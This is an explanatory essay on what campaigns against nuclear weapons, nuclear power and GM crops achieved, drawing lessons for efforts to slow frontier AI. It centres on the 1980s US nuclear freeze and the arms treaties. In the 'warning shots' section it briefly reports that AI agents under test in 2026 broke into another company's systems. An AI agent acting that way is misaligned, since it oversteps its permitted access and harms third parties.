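# What grassroots campaigns against nuclear weapons, GM crops and nuclear power achieved, and what that suggests for campaigns to slow AI

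## Three movements, and how to tell what a campaign achieved

Since the 1960s, citizens in the United States and Europe have organised to stop or slow technologies that governments and large companies wanted to build. Three of the best-known campaigns are those against nuclear power stations, the American campaign of the 1980s for a "freeze" on nuclear weapons, and those since the 1990s against genetically modified (GM) crops. All three attracted many volunteers, but the larger campaigns did not consistently achieve more.

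The freeze campaign won nearly every public vote on its proposal. In the autumn of 1982, voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties it lost in only three localities, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze* (1985) gives a smaller count of 25 victories on 28 ballots, a similar proportion. In June 1982, nearly a million people had rallied in New York. Congress was harder to win. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in 1982 and passed a heavily amended one the next year, but the Senate then set the idea aside by 58 to 40. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated the treaty that the campaign wanted.

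Europe's opponents of GM crops never drew such crowds. Charlie Harrison's study of their protests, *Go Mobilize* (2023), found no demonstration of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. Yet from October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM products for about five years, and in 2023 European farmers were growing only one GM crop.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. People who want to slow it look to these cases because, like the earlier campaigners, they face rich companies and governments with a stake in the technology, and fear a harm that lies mostly in the future. They disagree about how far to copy earlier mass movements, a dispute described in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* on the AI news site Transformer. The record of those movements is relevant to that disagreement.

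### The technologies and their opponents

By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, most feared the next generation of missiles, which were being designed to destroy the other side's weapons and would give each government a reason to fire first in a crisis. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft that carried them. Each side could keep and maintain its existing weapons until later talks reduced their numbers. Peace groups had been asking for the United States alone to halt, and Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a mutual halt. Alarm grew after 1981, when officials in Ronald Reagan's new administration spoke of fighting and surviving a nuclear war. The campaign spread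 from pacifist organisations to the main churches, doctors' groups and 25 national trade unions. Its organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis, away from the East Coast peace groups, to keep the campaign respectable in the middle of the country.

Nuclear power stations make electricity from the heat released by splitting uranium atoms. Opponents feared an accident that would scatter radioactive material over the surrounding land, and waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. Some wanted only to keep a plant out of their district. Others demanded a moratorium (a halt to approvals or building) or a phase-out (a legal timetable for closing plants already running). In the United States, they worked mainly through official channels until the mid-1970s. According to *The Movement Action Plan*, by the activist Bill Moyer (1987), 1,414 members of the Clamshell Alliance occupied the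 site of a future plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in spring 1977 and spent the next 12 days in jail. Hundreds of new local groups formed in the following months. In West Germany, opponents helped build a political party, the Greens, on an anti-nuclear platform.

GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. The varieties that reached farms in the 1990s mostly resisted insects or survived weedkiller, which helped farmers and seed companies but had little noticeable benefit for shoppers. Critics feared that the crops would poison people or animals and damage ecosystems. Many also thought it wrong to alter nature in this way, hence the slogan "Frankenfoods". Their main corporate target was the American seed company Monsanto. They wanted governments to stop approving the crops and supermarkets to stop selling them, though in the United States they mainly demanded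 labels. The European coalition included environmental organisations such as Friends of the Earth, consumer associations, religious groups and farmers. Its members leafleted shops, blocked ships and tore up trial fields. Their best-known result was a *de facto* moratorium, in which officials granted no approvals even though no law ordered a halt.

### Why credit is hard to assign

In each case, other things were happening at the same time as the protests. American protest against nuclear power was already growing when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in March 1979, and reactors were becoming far more expensive to build in the same years. Europe's dispute over GM food began in 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, which was unrelated to genetic modification but greatly affected trust in food regulators. Green parties then entered several European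 governments. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985 with his own reasons to want fewer nuclear missiles.

The political scientist Felix Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, calls this problem causal complexity. Parties, interest groups, the press and public opinion all act on policy at the same time as a movement does, so Kolb asks for evidence of the steps by which a particular activity led to a particular decision, such as a minister's private notes about the fear of losing a seat. Showing that policy changed as protest grew, or that a new law followed a march, is not enough.

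Policy also affects protest. The sociologist Marco Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, counted American protests year by year and found that those against nuclear power peaked just after Three Mile Island and then declined, in part because the industry had nearly collapsed, leaving little to oppose. The yearly totals therefore cannot show whether protest mattered, even if the industry fared worst when protest was weakest.

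Comparing places helps somewhat in judging what a campaign achieved. *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003) compares the European Union's severe restrictions on GM crops with the permissive approvals of the United States, which at the time required no labels. The crops were largely the same in both places, so they alone cannot explain the difference. But Europe also had a recent food scare and a different way of making rules, and the comparison does not separate their effects from those of the protests. The choice of cases is also biased. Kolb points out that scholars have written much more about the anti-nuclear movement in countries where it was strong, such as France and Germany, than in countries where it was weak, such as Belgium and Japan, which makes it almost impossible to test whether strength matters. The same objection applies to the three movements here,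 which people remember because they were large or seemed to work.

### Counterfactual effect

A campaign's achievement, or counterfactual effect, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the campaign, so any figure for the effect is an estimate.

Suppose a country is considering a moratorium on some technology, and a protest campaign raises the chance of it passing from 20% to 50%. An increase of 30 percentage points is a large effect, but the moratorium is still as likely to fail as to pass, so a defeat would not show that the campaign was useless.

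A victory would not prove that the campaign caused it, either. Imagine 100 such countries, all with campaigns, and assume that protest never prevents a moratorium that would have happened anyway. Fifty countries adopt a moratorium, and 20 of those would have done so without any protest. An activist in one of the fifty therefore has a 40% chance of living in a country where the campaign made no difference. If the chance of a moratorium were instead 95% with protest and 90% without, campaigners would nearly always see one adopted, but about 95% of those moratoriums would have happened anyway.

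The subtraction works just as well for years of delay or numbers of plants cancelled. The result depends on what we imagine removing, since a single group or march usually has a far smaller effect than a whole movement. A volunteer deciding how to spend a weekend needs to know the smaller effect, which is also harder to estimate.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) applies this measure to cases including the freeze, Germany's exit from nuclear power and the European halt on GM approvals, and gives the results as ranges. The ranges are one person's judgement. Harrison spent two to four hours on most cases and 70 to 80 on GM crops, and discloses having taken part in AI protests.

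### Three models of influence

Giugni sorts accounts of how protest might change policy into three models, which differ in what else has to be present and when. A hypothetical town council that has agreed to license a waste incinerator can illustrate all three.

In the direct-effect model, a movement changes policy on its own. For example, protesters block the road to the incinerator site for six months. Most residents are indifferent and every councillor still wants the plant, but policing the road becomes too expensive and the council withdraws the licence.

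In the indirect-effect model, protest first changes public opinion or wins over politicians, and that opinion or those allies then change the policy. In the town, a year of marches and leaflets turns a contented public against the incinerator. The marches stop, but at the next election candidates notice the public's hostility and promise to cancel the incinerator, and the winners do so.

In the joint-effect model, protest works only while it has political allies, favourable public opinion or both. Say that a few councillors have opposed the incinerator for years but keep losing the vote. When residents start filling the public gallery, those councillors can force the question back onto the agenda and frighten two colleagues into changing sides. The councillors would have kept losing without the residents, who in turn needed someone on the council to table the motion.

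The last two models are easy to confuse because both involve allies and public opinion, but they differ in timing. In the indirect-effect model, protest creates the support and can then stop, whereas in the joint-effect model, protest and support have to occur at the same time. This affects the arithmetic above, because under the joint-effect model the same march might add 30 points in one year and nothing in another.

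Giugni, whose statistical tests favoured the joint-effect model, also takes seriously the possibility that all three models are wrong. Protesters are minorities with little power, and policy may change almost wholly because of parties, officials and the wider public. Giugni also expected governments to give way least where an issue touches the core interests of the state and where foreign powers limit what they can do. A nuclear freeze faced both obstacles and also needed Moscow's agreement, whereas a halt to GM approvals needed only enough European governments to withhold their consent.

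### What to look for in each case

Policy change is the obvious thing to look for. It means a change in what a government requires, permits or pays for, and it is easy to overcount. The freeze resolutions before Congress in 1982 and 1983 expressed an opinion and had no legal force, so passing them would not have stopped any missiles. Scholars also measure policy in different ways. Kolb cites two studies of how civil rights protest affected American law on equal employment. One counted the sponsors of bills and found no influence, while the other scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence.

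Campaigns also have side effects, good or bad, that the movement didn't intend. A country that closes its reactors must get electricity from another source or use less. A restricted activity may move to another place, firm or technology, which is called displacement. Kolb observes that unintended results sometimes contradict a movement's goals, and that few researchers have studied them systematically.

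A campaign can also provoke backlash, meaning action by opponents that works against its aims. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration had organised "a huge effort" against the freeze, which included officials from the CIA, the Defense Department and the State Department. Opponents of a local or state law can also try pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one.

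The remaining question is whether the change survives the next election, lawsuit or energy crisis. A *de facto* moratorium is fragile because nobody has to repeal anything to end it.

A campaign can achieve a harmful goal or fail to achieve a wise one, so its success doesn't show whether it deserved to win. Geoffrey Miller, who broadly supports nuclear power and GM crops, commented on Harrison's study that he was at first reluctant to learn from people who had opposed these technologies. He then argued for separating a movement's goals from its strategies.

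### Trigger events and warning shots

Movements often grow suddenly after a single event, which Moyer calls a trigger event. Anna Rose, in *Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan*, describes it as a shocking incident that reveals a social problem to the public in a new and vivid way. It can be an accident or a deliberate act. Her examples are the arrest of Rosa Parks on a Montgomery bus in 1955 and NATO's announcement in 1979 that it would deploy new American nuclear missiles in Europe.

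A warning shot is an accident or incident, short of catastrophe, that shows a technology can do great harm. It differs from a trigger event, which draws attention but need not be evidence of danger. Three Mile Island was both. The cloning of Dolly the sheep, which became public in February 1997, was only a trigger event. *Go Mobilize* counts it among the events that turned European attention to GM food, although the cloning was not evidence about whether GM food was safe. A warning shot can also draw little attention, if only specialists notice it or if the public has grown used to such incidents.

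Recent AI news offers an example of each. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a September 2026 resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. The post accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, but it harmed nobody and demonstrated no new danger. In July 2026, by contrast, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and the researcher Theo Bearman told Common Dreams that this was "a quintessential warning shot".

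Even a clear warning may not lead to action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay by writers who favour an immediate halt to frontier AI, lists four conditions for it to do so. The event must come early enough to act on, people must blame AI for it, they must respond by wanting less AI rather than more of it for defence, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. The essay cites COVID-19 as a cautionary example, since the pandemic caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths but led to surprisingly little preparation for the next one.

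## The US nuclear freeze campaign: votes won, weapons still built

### From a unilateral to a bilateral demand

In 1979 American peace groups were seeking a unilateral halt, which didn't need Soviet consent but had little chance with voters who distrusted the Soviet Union and thought a halt would let it get ahead. Far more people accepted Randall Forsberg's bilateral version, in which each country could check on the other. But American votes alone could not bring about a bilateral freeze, and until the Soviet Union agreed to one, a politician could support both the freeze and new weapons.

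Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, had the same idea at about the same time. In 1979 he proposed a mutual halt as an amendment to SALT II, a treaty before the Senate that limited US and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Randy Kehler, an organiser at a peace centre in western Massachusetts who later became the campaign's first national coordinator, heard of the amendment that autumn. In an interview for WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, he recalled that the treaty's lists of permitted weapons baffled people, but he could ask a neighbour in one sentence whether both countries should stop.

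Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984. According to Wittner, the campaign would first unite the peace organisations, then win over major interest groups, then persuade middle America through a large public education programme, and only then take the issue into elections. Veterans of earlier movements wanted this order because they expected to lose in Washington without broad support around the country.

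The campaign began to depart from the plan almost immediately. In January 1980, Kehler's group started collecting signatures for a local ballot, three months before Forsberg and her allies published the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". The campaign's national leaders feared an early defeat, but in November voters approved the freeze in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. On the same day, Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to build up the armed forces. According to the historian Henry Maar in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Reagan carried 33 of the towns that voted on the freeze, and 30 of those approved it.

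Kehler telephoned newsrooms about the result until three in the morning, and almost all turned the story down, but *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, printed it. Jo and Nick Seidita, a couple in California, read the article and began organising in their church network. Two years later their state voted on the freeze.

### Growth, ballots and polls

The national campaign held its founding conference in March 1981 and had a budget of about $40,000 for its first year. It grew rapidly in early 1982, partly for reasons its organisers did not control. Huge demonstrations in Europe against new American missiles had been front-page news the previous autumn, and Kehler remembered a joke that the campaign doubled in size every time Reagan opened his mouth. In March, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and the national press took notice. Local groups then formed faster than the St.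 Louis office could list them, and donors rang to ask where to send cheques.

David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that mass campaigns on nuclear weapons usually follow open disagreement among parties, officials or other powerful groups. Experts who are losing the argument inside government turn to the public for help. The freeze years fit this pattern. SALT II had failed in the Senate, and many arms control specialists had lost their influence. Roger Molander, who had worked on nuclear weapons for the National Security Council under three presidents, organised a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities in April 1982. His organisation was separate from the freeze campaign, but it alarmed the same public.

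The freeze campaign was also one of many groups behind the New York rally of 12 June 1982. Macmillan's *Calling to Halt* estimates the crowd at about 750,000, fewer than Wittner does. Even at that size, it was the largest political rally the country had seen.

That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a freeze. Wisconsin approved it in September, and eight of the nine states voting in November also approved it. Arizona rejected it. The most closely watched contest was in California, Reagan's home state, where supporters had gathered more than 750,000 signatures. They spent about $2 million on advertisements and won 52% to 48%. On the same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who had opposed the measure, to the Senate. As in western Massachusetts, many supporters of a freeze voted for candidates who opposed it.

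Most of these ballots were advisory. California's measure, for instance, had the governor send a letter to the president and other federal officials. After the November victories, Kehler and Forsberg helped assemble a delegation of scientists, clergy and politicians and asked to see Reagan. The White House eventually sent a one-paragraph form letter that thanked them for their support and said the president was too busy.

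Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour of the freeze and 20% against, almost the same as in six polls in 1982. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it.

Much of this support was shallow, however. In a *Newsweek* poll in March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze, but 43% were unaware of the campaign. Kehler grew more sceptical of polls in 1983, when majorities also said they liked Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. He concluded that people who approved of an idea were often unwilling to do anything for it. A congressional aide interviewed in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration* remembered polls in which Americans supported Reagan's military build-up as long as arms control did not suffer. A member of Congress could reasonably think that voting for both the build-up and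 arms control would please most constituents.

### What Congress voted for

The 1980–84 plan left Congress until late, but Senator Edward Kennedy, who was preparing to run for president, changed the timetable. On 10 March 1982 he and Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in the Senate, and Representatives Edward Markey and Jonathan Bingham introduced one in the House. Kehler and Forsberg had spoken to Kennedy by phone beforehand. They worried that the campaign was moving too fast, but felt unable to refuse.

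The sponsors also changed the demand. In her "Call", Forsberg had asked the two countries to adopt a freeze. Kennedy and Hatfield asked them to "decide when and how" to achieve one. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) prints both texts. The House version voted on on 5 August 1982 contained the same phrase. Members replaced it, by a margin of two votes, with a resolution that the administration supported. Kehler later called this vote the campaign's real peak in Congress because members had voted on a "pure" freeze, though the text was already weaker than Forsberg's.

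The midterm elections that November added 20 to 30 freeze supporters to the House, by the aide's estimate, mostly because voters were angry about the economy. The House began debating the resolution in March 1983 and passed it on 4 May by 278 to 149.

The House resolution required little. According to the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, it set out aims for American negotiators and let the United States go on modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace an old weapon with another of the same type. Opponents also won a late amendment under which any freeze would lapse unless reductions followed within a set time, according to a report reprinted in Papers Past's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*. Reagan publicly welcomed the amendment.

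Even this nonbinding resolution went no further, because the Senate set a freeze aside that October and again a year later, when the vote was 55 to 42 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 654*).

### The MX vote

On 24 May 1983, soon after passing the freeze resolution, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for buying the MX missile and developing a way to base it, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*. The MX, a new intercontinental missile with ten warheads that could each hit a different target, was one of the weapons a freeze would have stopped. Maar places this vote a week after the freeze resolution, but the roll calls are 20 days apart.

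The totals also show that at least 82 members voted for both the freeze and the MX, about three in ten of the resolution's 278 supporters. On 4 May, 149 members had opposed the freeze and at most eight of the House's 435 members had not voted. Even if all 157 then voted for the MX, its other 82 votes must have come from members who had supported the freeze. If 27 of those 82 had voted against the missile, it would have lost.

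Activists called such members "freeze phonies". Markey's former aide argued that because the freeze was mutual, they could support it and still consistently fund American weapons while the Soviet Union was building its own. Kehler accepted that there was no formal contradiction, but guessed that fewer than 100 of the resolution's supporters, and perhaps only 50, truly wanted a freeze. For the others, he thought, it was a "throwaway vote" with no consequences. That guess may be too harsh, since more than half of the resolution's supporters could have opposed the MX. But the bilateral condition that made the freeze popular also made it easy for politicians to endorse it without giving anything up.

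Other votes on the MX went better for the campaign. In December 1982, a month after the ballot victories, the House had refused $988 million for building the missile in 1983. Fifty Republicans opposed Reagan. The Christian Science Monitor's *On the MX, Congress follows public* reported that this was the first time in memory that either chamber had voted against a nuclear weapon, and linked the vote to the elections and to public fear of nuclear war. But the next day, according to Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted*, the House shouted down attempts to cut $3.9 billion for the B-1 bomber. The MX also lost support because the administration kept changing its plan for where to put the missiles, which had nothing to do with the freeze.

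After May 1983 the margins narrowed. An attempt to cut production money failed by 220 to 207 in July, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983), and another failed by 217 to 208 in November, according to Southern Changes' *Southerners in Congress Save the MX* (1984). Congress later limited the programme to 50 missiles, half what the administration had wanted. The freeze campaign probably contributed to that limit by making votes against a nuclear weapon safer. How much it contributed is hard to say, because the MX was expensive and had critics who did not support a freeze.

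### The administration's counter-campaign

Reagan's officials took the movement seriously from the spring of 1982. Robert McFarlane, then deputy national security adviser, chaired an interdepartmental group that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity service. He told its members and their deputies to travel the country and speak against the freeze. Elizabeth Dole, who ran the White House office that dealt with outside groups, created a "Wisconsin Anti Freeze Effort" whose staff pressed the state's governor and placed newspaper articles. At the time, the administration denied campaigning against the ballot measures. Despite this effort, nine of the ten states approved them.

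White House memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library also show a subtler approach. Red Cavaney, a White House official, advised colleagues against mocking people who supported a freeze for moral reasons. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration should use the word "freeze" itself, because it would not otherwise win over any significant part of the movement. Officials also looked for issues that could divide the campaign's supporters. Jon Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) describes a plan to stress Reagan's opposition to abortion to draw Catholics away from bishops who favoured a freeze.

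On 11 November 1982, nine days after the main ballot victories, Reagan told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the movement. Asked for evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a House Intelligence Committee report. The committee's chairman, Edward Boland, replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed, managed or manipulated the campaign. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 supported Boland. Peterson notes that the Soviet government did hope to exploit Western peace protests, especially those against the missiles for Europe.

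Reagan kept making the accusation, and local opponents repeated it when city councils and state legislatures debated the freeze. Kehler saw no resulting fall in public support, and the polls support his view. Peterson thinks the accusation may still have raised some doubt, because the campaign had no single leader with the standing to answer the president.

Opponents had a more substantial argument about the military balance. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, counted three new or improved American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least 19 Soviet ones. It argued that a freeze would preserve a Soviet lead, would be very hard to verify, and would leave Moscow no reason to give up weapons in later talks. Forsberg's side thought the two arsenals were roughly equal. Peterson judged that the Soviet Union clearly led in land-based missiles and the United States led at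 sea and in the air, so which country was ahead depended on which weapons one counted. Kehler recalled that the claim that a freeze would "lock us into inferiority" became the opposition's main slogan.

### The 1984 election

The last stage of the original plan was electoral, and in 1984 the campaign got much of what it wanted. The Democratic Party put the freeze in its platform, and activists set up Freeze Voter '84 to work for sympathetic candidates. Walter Mondale, the party's presidential nominee, met disarmament leaders and told them what they hoped to hear, according to Kehler, but spoke much more cautiously to general audiences. In the debates he tried to sound tough, and Kehler thought Reagan came across as the candidate of peace.

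Reagan was by then offering missile defence and speaking more gently about the Soviet Union, and he won easily. The movement may have helped push him towards that language, even though it did not defeat him. Markey's aide believed that the freeze had helped candidates in some House and Senate races but that no issue could have saved Mondale. The result also fits the voting of 1980 and 1982, when freeze supporters had regularly chosen candidates for other reasons. With Reagan in office for another four years and a Republican majority in the Senate, there was no prospect of a freeze treaty in the near future.

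### Why the campaign declined

Meyer argues that people join mass movements when they think the authorities have lost control of a danger. Marching seems less necessary once political institutions appear able to manage the danger, even if it remains. Politicians can create that impression by adopting a weaker version of a movement's demand. Meyer rejects the common view that the public simply gets tired of an issue, and observes that the freeze campaign faded as Reagan moderated his rhetoric, although military spending was still rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe.

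Kennedy brought the freeze national attention but loosened its wording, and the House passed a version that stopped no weapons. Senator Alan Cranston said he supported the freeze but voted for the B-1 bomber, a record that anti-nuclear activists attacked in FoundSF's *Senator Alan Cranston* (1983). Kehler thought the campaign had made matters worse by breaking the freeze into small proposals that Congress might accept. He said lobbyists have to bargain that way, but when the citizens' movement did it too, nobody was left to press for the whole demand.

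Loss of press coverage is a rival explanation for the campaign's slowdown. Wittner reports that coverage fell quickly after 1983 and thinks this contributed. The timing makes it doubtful as the main cause. Journalists had ignored the 1980 vote, and the campaign had grown anyway. Even at its height, coverage was uneven. In *Nuking the Freeze*, an article in a Harvard student newspaper, Errol Louis (1982) complained that reporters had treated the November elections as a verdict on Reagan's economic policy and neglected the referendums. Kehler said that the campaign had more money and more local groups going into the 1984 election than ever before, although the press had largely moved on. Its conference that December, a month after Reagan's victory, was its best attended. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the organisation outlasted its publicity by at least a year. The lack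 of coverage may still have hurt the campaign later, since the publicity of 1982 had brought in so many of its groups and donors.

Some participants blamed strategy instead, and many local activists were bitter that the campaign had gone to Congress before it was ready. Markey's aide disagreed, arguing that presidents dominate foreign policy and that an early fight in Congress was a good way to pressure them. Kehler doubted that he and Forsberg could have acted very differently when two senators were offering to help. On the joint-effect model, turning the senators away would have deprived the campaign of allies it needed.

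Peterson faults the campaign's loose structure, which left it badly prepared for a coordinated attack from the White House. But the same looseness had allowed hundreds of groups to form without permission or help from St. Louis. In California, one activist complained that the $2 million spent on advertisements had done nothing to build networks that could produce 100 letters to a member of Congress at short notice. This criticism is stronger than Peterson's, because the campaign lacked that kind of pressure when the House took up the MX missile.

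Of these explanations, absorption fits the sequence of events best. Kehler dated the sense that the campaign was unravelling to after the 1984 election, which the party that had taken up the freeze lost. Absorption is hard to separate from strategic error, because the leaders' decision to work with Congress gave politicians the chance to dilute the demand. It is also uncertain whether people left because they felt reassured, as Meyer's theory implies, or because they had lost. The surviving accounts do not show how many volunteers left for each reason.

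In 1987 the campaign merged with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), an older disarmament group that had been prominent in the 1960s. The combined organisation, now called Peace Action, took up issues beyond the freeze.

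## Did the freeze campaign help to bring about the arms treaties?

In December 1987, the year the freeze campaign merged with SANE, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' medium-range land-based missiles. In July 1991 Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited each side to 6,000 deployed long-range warheads. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992.

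Wittner concludes that the campaign, with its allies at home and abroad, "succeeded in securing its objectives". But Bush told voters in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd."

### Four explanations

Wittner attributes the treaties to pressure from protest, partly through Congress and nervous European governments. If he is right, American positions should have softened when and where protest was strongest, and officials should have mentioned the protests in private.

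Bush's explanation was "peace through strength". On this view, the American build-up convinced Moscow that it could not win an arms race. If so, Soviet concessions should have come after new American weapons arrived, and Soviet records should show leaders struggling to keep up.

A third group of historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, stresses Reagan's own long-standing hatred of nuclear weapons. If they are right, he should have pursued abolition against his advisers' wishes and continued after the protests faded. The last explanation is that Gorbachev's choices were decisive. If so, soon after he took power in March 1985, Moscow should have begun accepting offers it had earlier refused.

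Several of these could be true at once. Stephanie Freeman's book *Dreams for a Decade* (2023) credits both protest and the two leaders' own convictions, and argues that activists brought arms talks forward, influenced their content and helped to end the Cold War.

### European protest and the zero option

The largest protests in 1981 were in Europe. In December 1979, NATO had responded to new Soviet SS-20 missiles by deciding to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles there, due in late 1983. It had also offered to negotiate over both the Soviet and the American missiles. In autumn 1981, about 500,000 people demonstrated in Rome, 400,000 in Amsterdam, 300,000 in Bonn, 250,000 in London and 200,000 in Brussels, according to Thangam's review of *Dreams for a Decade*.

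On 18 November Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Several officials later admitted they had expected Moscow to refuse. Thomas Graham, of the government's arms control agency, said the purpose was to make the talks fail so that the missiles could be deployed. His account and others appear in an extract from a 2003 book by Wittner, *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan*. Other officials denied any such trick, but they too linked the proposal to the protests. On the evening of the announcement Richard Burt, a State Department official, told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

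Most of this testimony was given years later, but the written policy of 1981 supports it, because that policy gave American negotiators no fallback position. The timing also fits, but it suggests that the influence came from the European movement. *The SDI* (Angela Santese, 2023) shows that the White House worried much less about American protesters until 1982, so the freeze campaign deserves little credit for the zero option.

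The European marches did not stop missile deployment from beginning in late 1983, although the Dutch government put off its decision until 1985. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks when deployment began. Before then, allied leaders' fear of their voters had made Washington more flexible. In 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, took an informal "walk in the woods" with his Soviet counterpart and suggested giving up the Pershings in return for fewer SS-20s. By March 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz had persuaded Reagan to shelve the zero option and propose equal numbers of missiles. Neither proposal produced a deal. That September a commentator for the Soviet news agency Tass complained that another American offer smelled of the "odious pseudo-zero option", according to NZPA's *Missile offer rejected*.

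The 1987 treaty was much closer to the rigid offer of 1981 than to these compromises. Protest therefore helped to shape the treaty's terms by helping to prompt the 1981 offer, which some of its designers hoped would fail. The compromises that protest won later had little effect on the treaty.

### Reagan's change of tone and the start of strategic talks

The American campaign's influence is clearest in the spring of 1982. On 17 April, just over five weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

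White House papers from the same month show how much the campaign was on officials' minds. National Security Adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". On 16 April, the day before the broadcast, Red Cavaney warned that the issue could crowd out almost every other public concern except jobs. These memos, both quoted by Maar, are better evidence than memoirs because Clark and Cavaney wrote them before they knew how events would turn out.

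Reagan's language changed less abruptly than Wittner suggests. On 31 March he had already told reporters that everybody would lose a nuclear war, and in the April broadcast he presented his famous sentence as something that earlier presidents had also had to recognise (Reagan Library, 1982). Military planning was slower to change. *The Nuclear Arms Control Legacy of Ronald Reagan* (Arms Control Association) notes that a Pentagon document leaked that year stated that the United States "must prevail" in a nuclear war.

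Opening negotiations was a more substantial concession. On 9 May Reagan proposed talks on long-range weapons in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois. Santese traces the speech to recommendations from the interdepartmental group that worked against the freeze, and argues that Reagan had wanted to finish his military build-up before negotiating. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* quotes an unnamed official who told the *New York Times* a week before the speech that the administration wanted a simple plan quickly, to take "some of the steam" out of the freeze movements. Steven Miller had also predicted, in The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, that the movement might push the White House into strategic talks sooner than it wished.

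The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf looked for the same pattern across the Cold War. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) used case studies and a statistical analysis designed to separate the influence of protest from other factors, and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks. Revisiting this research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concluded that the freeze campaign had brought the Reagan administration into talks early and hurried its work on proposals, but that protest had little influence on the terms once serious bargaining began. Knopf had been a freeze activist and had worked against the MX missile, which makes the finding about the terms more persuasive, since it limits the credit his own movement can claim.

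Reagan's opening offer illustrates the limit. He asked for much deeper cuts in Soviet forces than in American ones, especially in land-based missiles, and left out bombers and air-launched cruise missiles, in which the United States led. The journalist Strobe Talbott joked that the proposal's acronym should be "STALL". Negotiators made no progress before the Soviet side left in 1983, and the two countries did not sign START until nine years after the Eureka speech. Starting the talks early may not have led to an earlier treaty.

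The campaign also had a slower influence through Congress, which limited the MX. At a 1993 conference in Princeton, Shultz and the former defence secretary Frank Carlucci said that the difficulty of deploying land-based missiles had pushed the United States towards START. Wittner reports their remarks in Boston Review and also cites Shultz's warning after the 1984 election that Congress would not fund important weapons without meaningful negotiations. Shultz and Carlucci were describing a weakness, which is hard to reconcile with the view that American strength alone produced the treaties. But the freeze campaign was only one cause of the MX's difficulties.

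### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme for a missile shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". If Reagan launched it to counter the freeze campaign, it was one of the campaign's most expensive unintended effects.

The timing suggests that the freeze campaign may have influenced the speech. The House had begun debating the freeze resolution a week earlier, and a vote on the MX missile was due in May. Two weeks before the speech, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but now he spoke of eliminating nuclear weapons. Santese sees this as the tactic that officials had discussed in 1982 for reassuring worried voters that the president shared their fears. The writer Frances FitzGerald also sees SDI as a response to domestic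 politics, meant to restore Reagan's popularity, rescue his arms programme and win over some of the movement's supporters.

Other evidence suggests different reasons for the initiative. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan credited recent advice from his staff, particularly the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services. On 29 March he told reporters that a future president could offer the technology to Moscow and then propose to give up all missiles, according to an account published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. That offer fits a sincere wish to abolish nuclear weapons better than a plan for military advantage. McFarlane later gave another reason, that the administration expected the Soviet Union to make concessions before anybody had to build the system.

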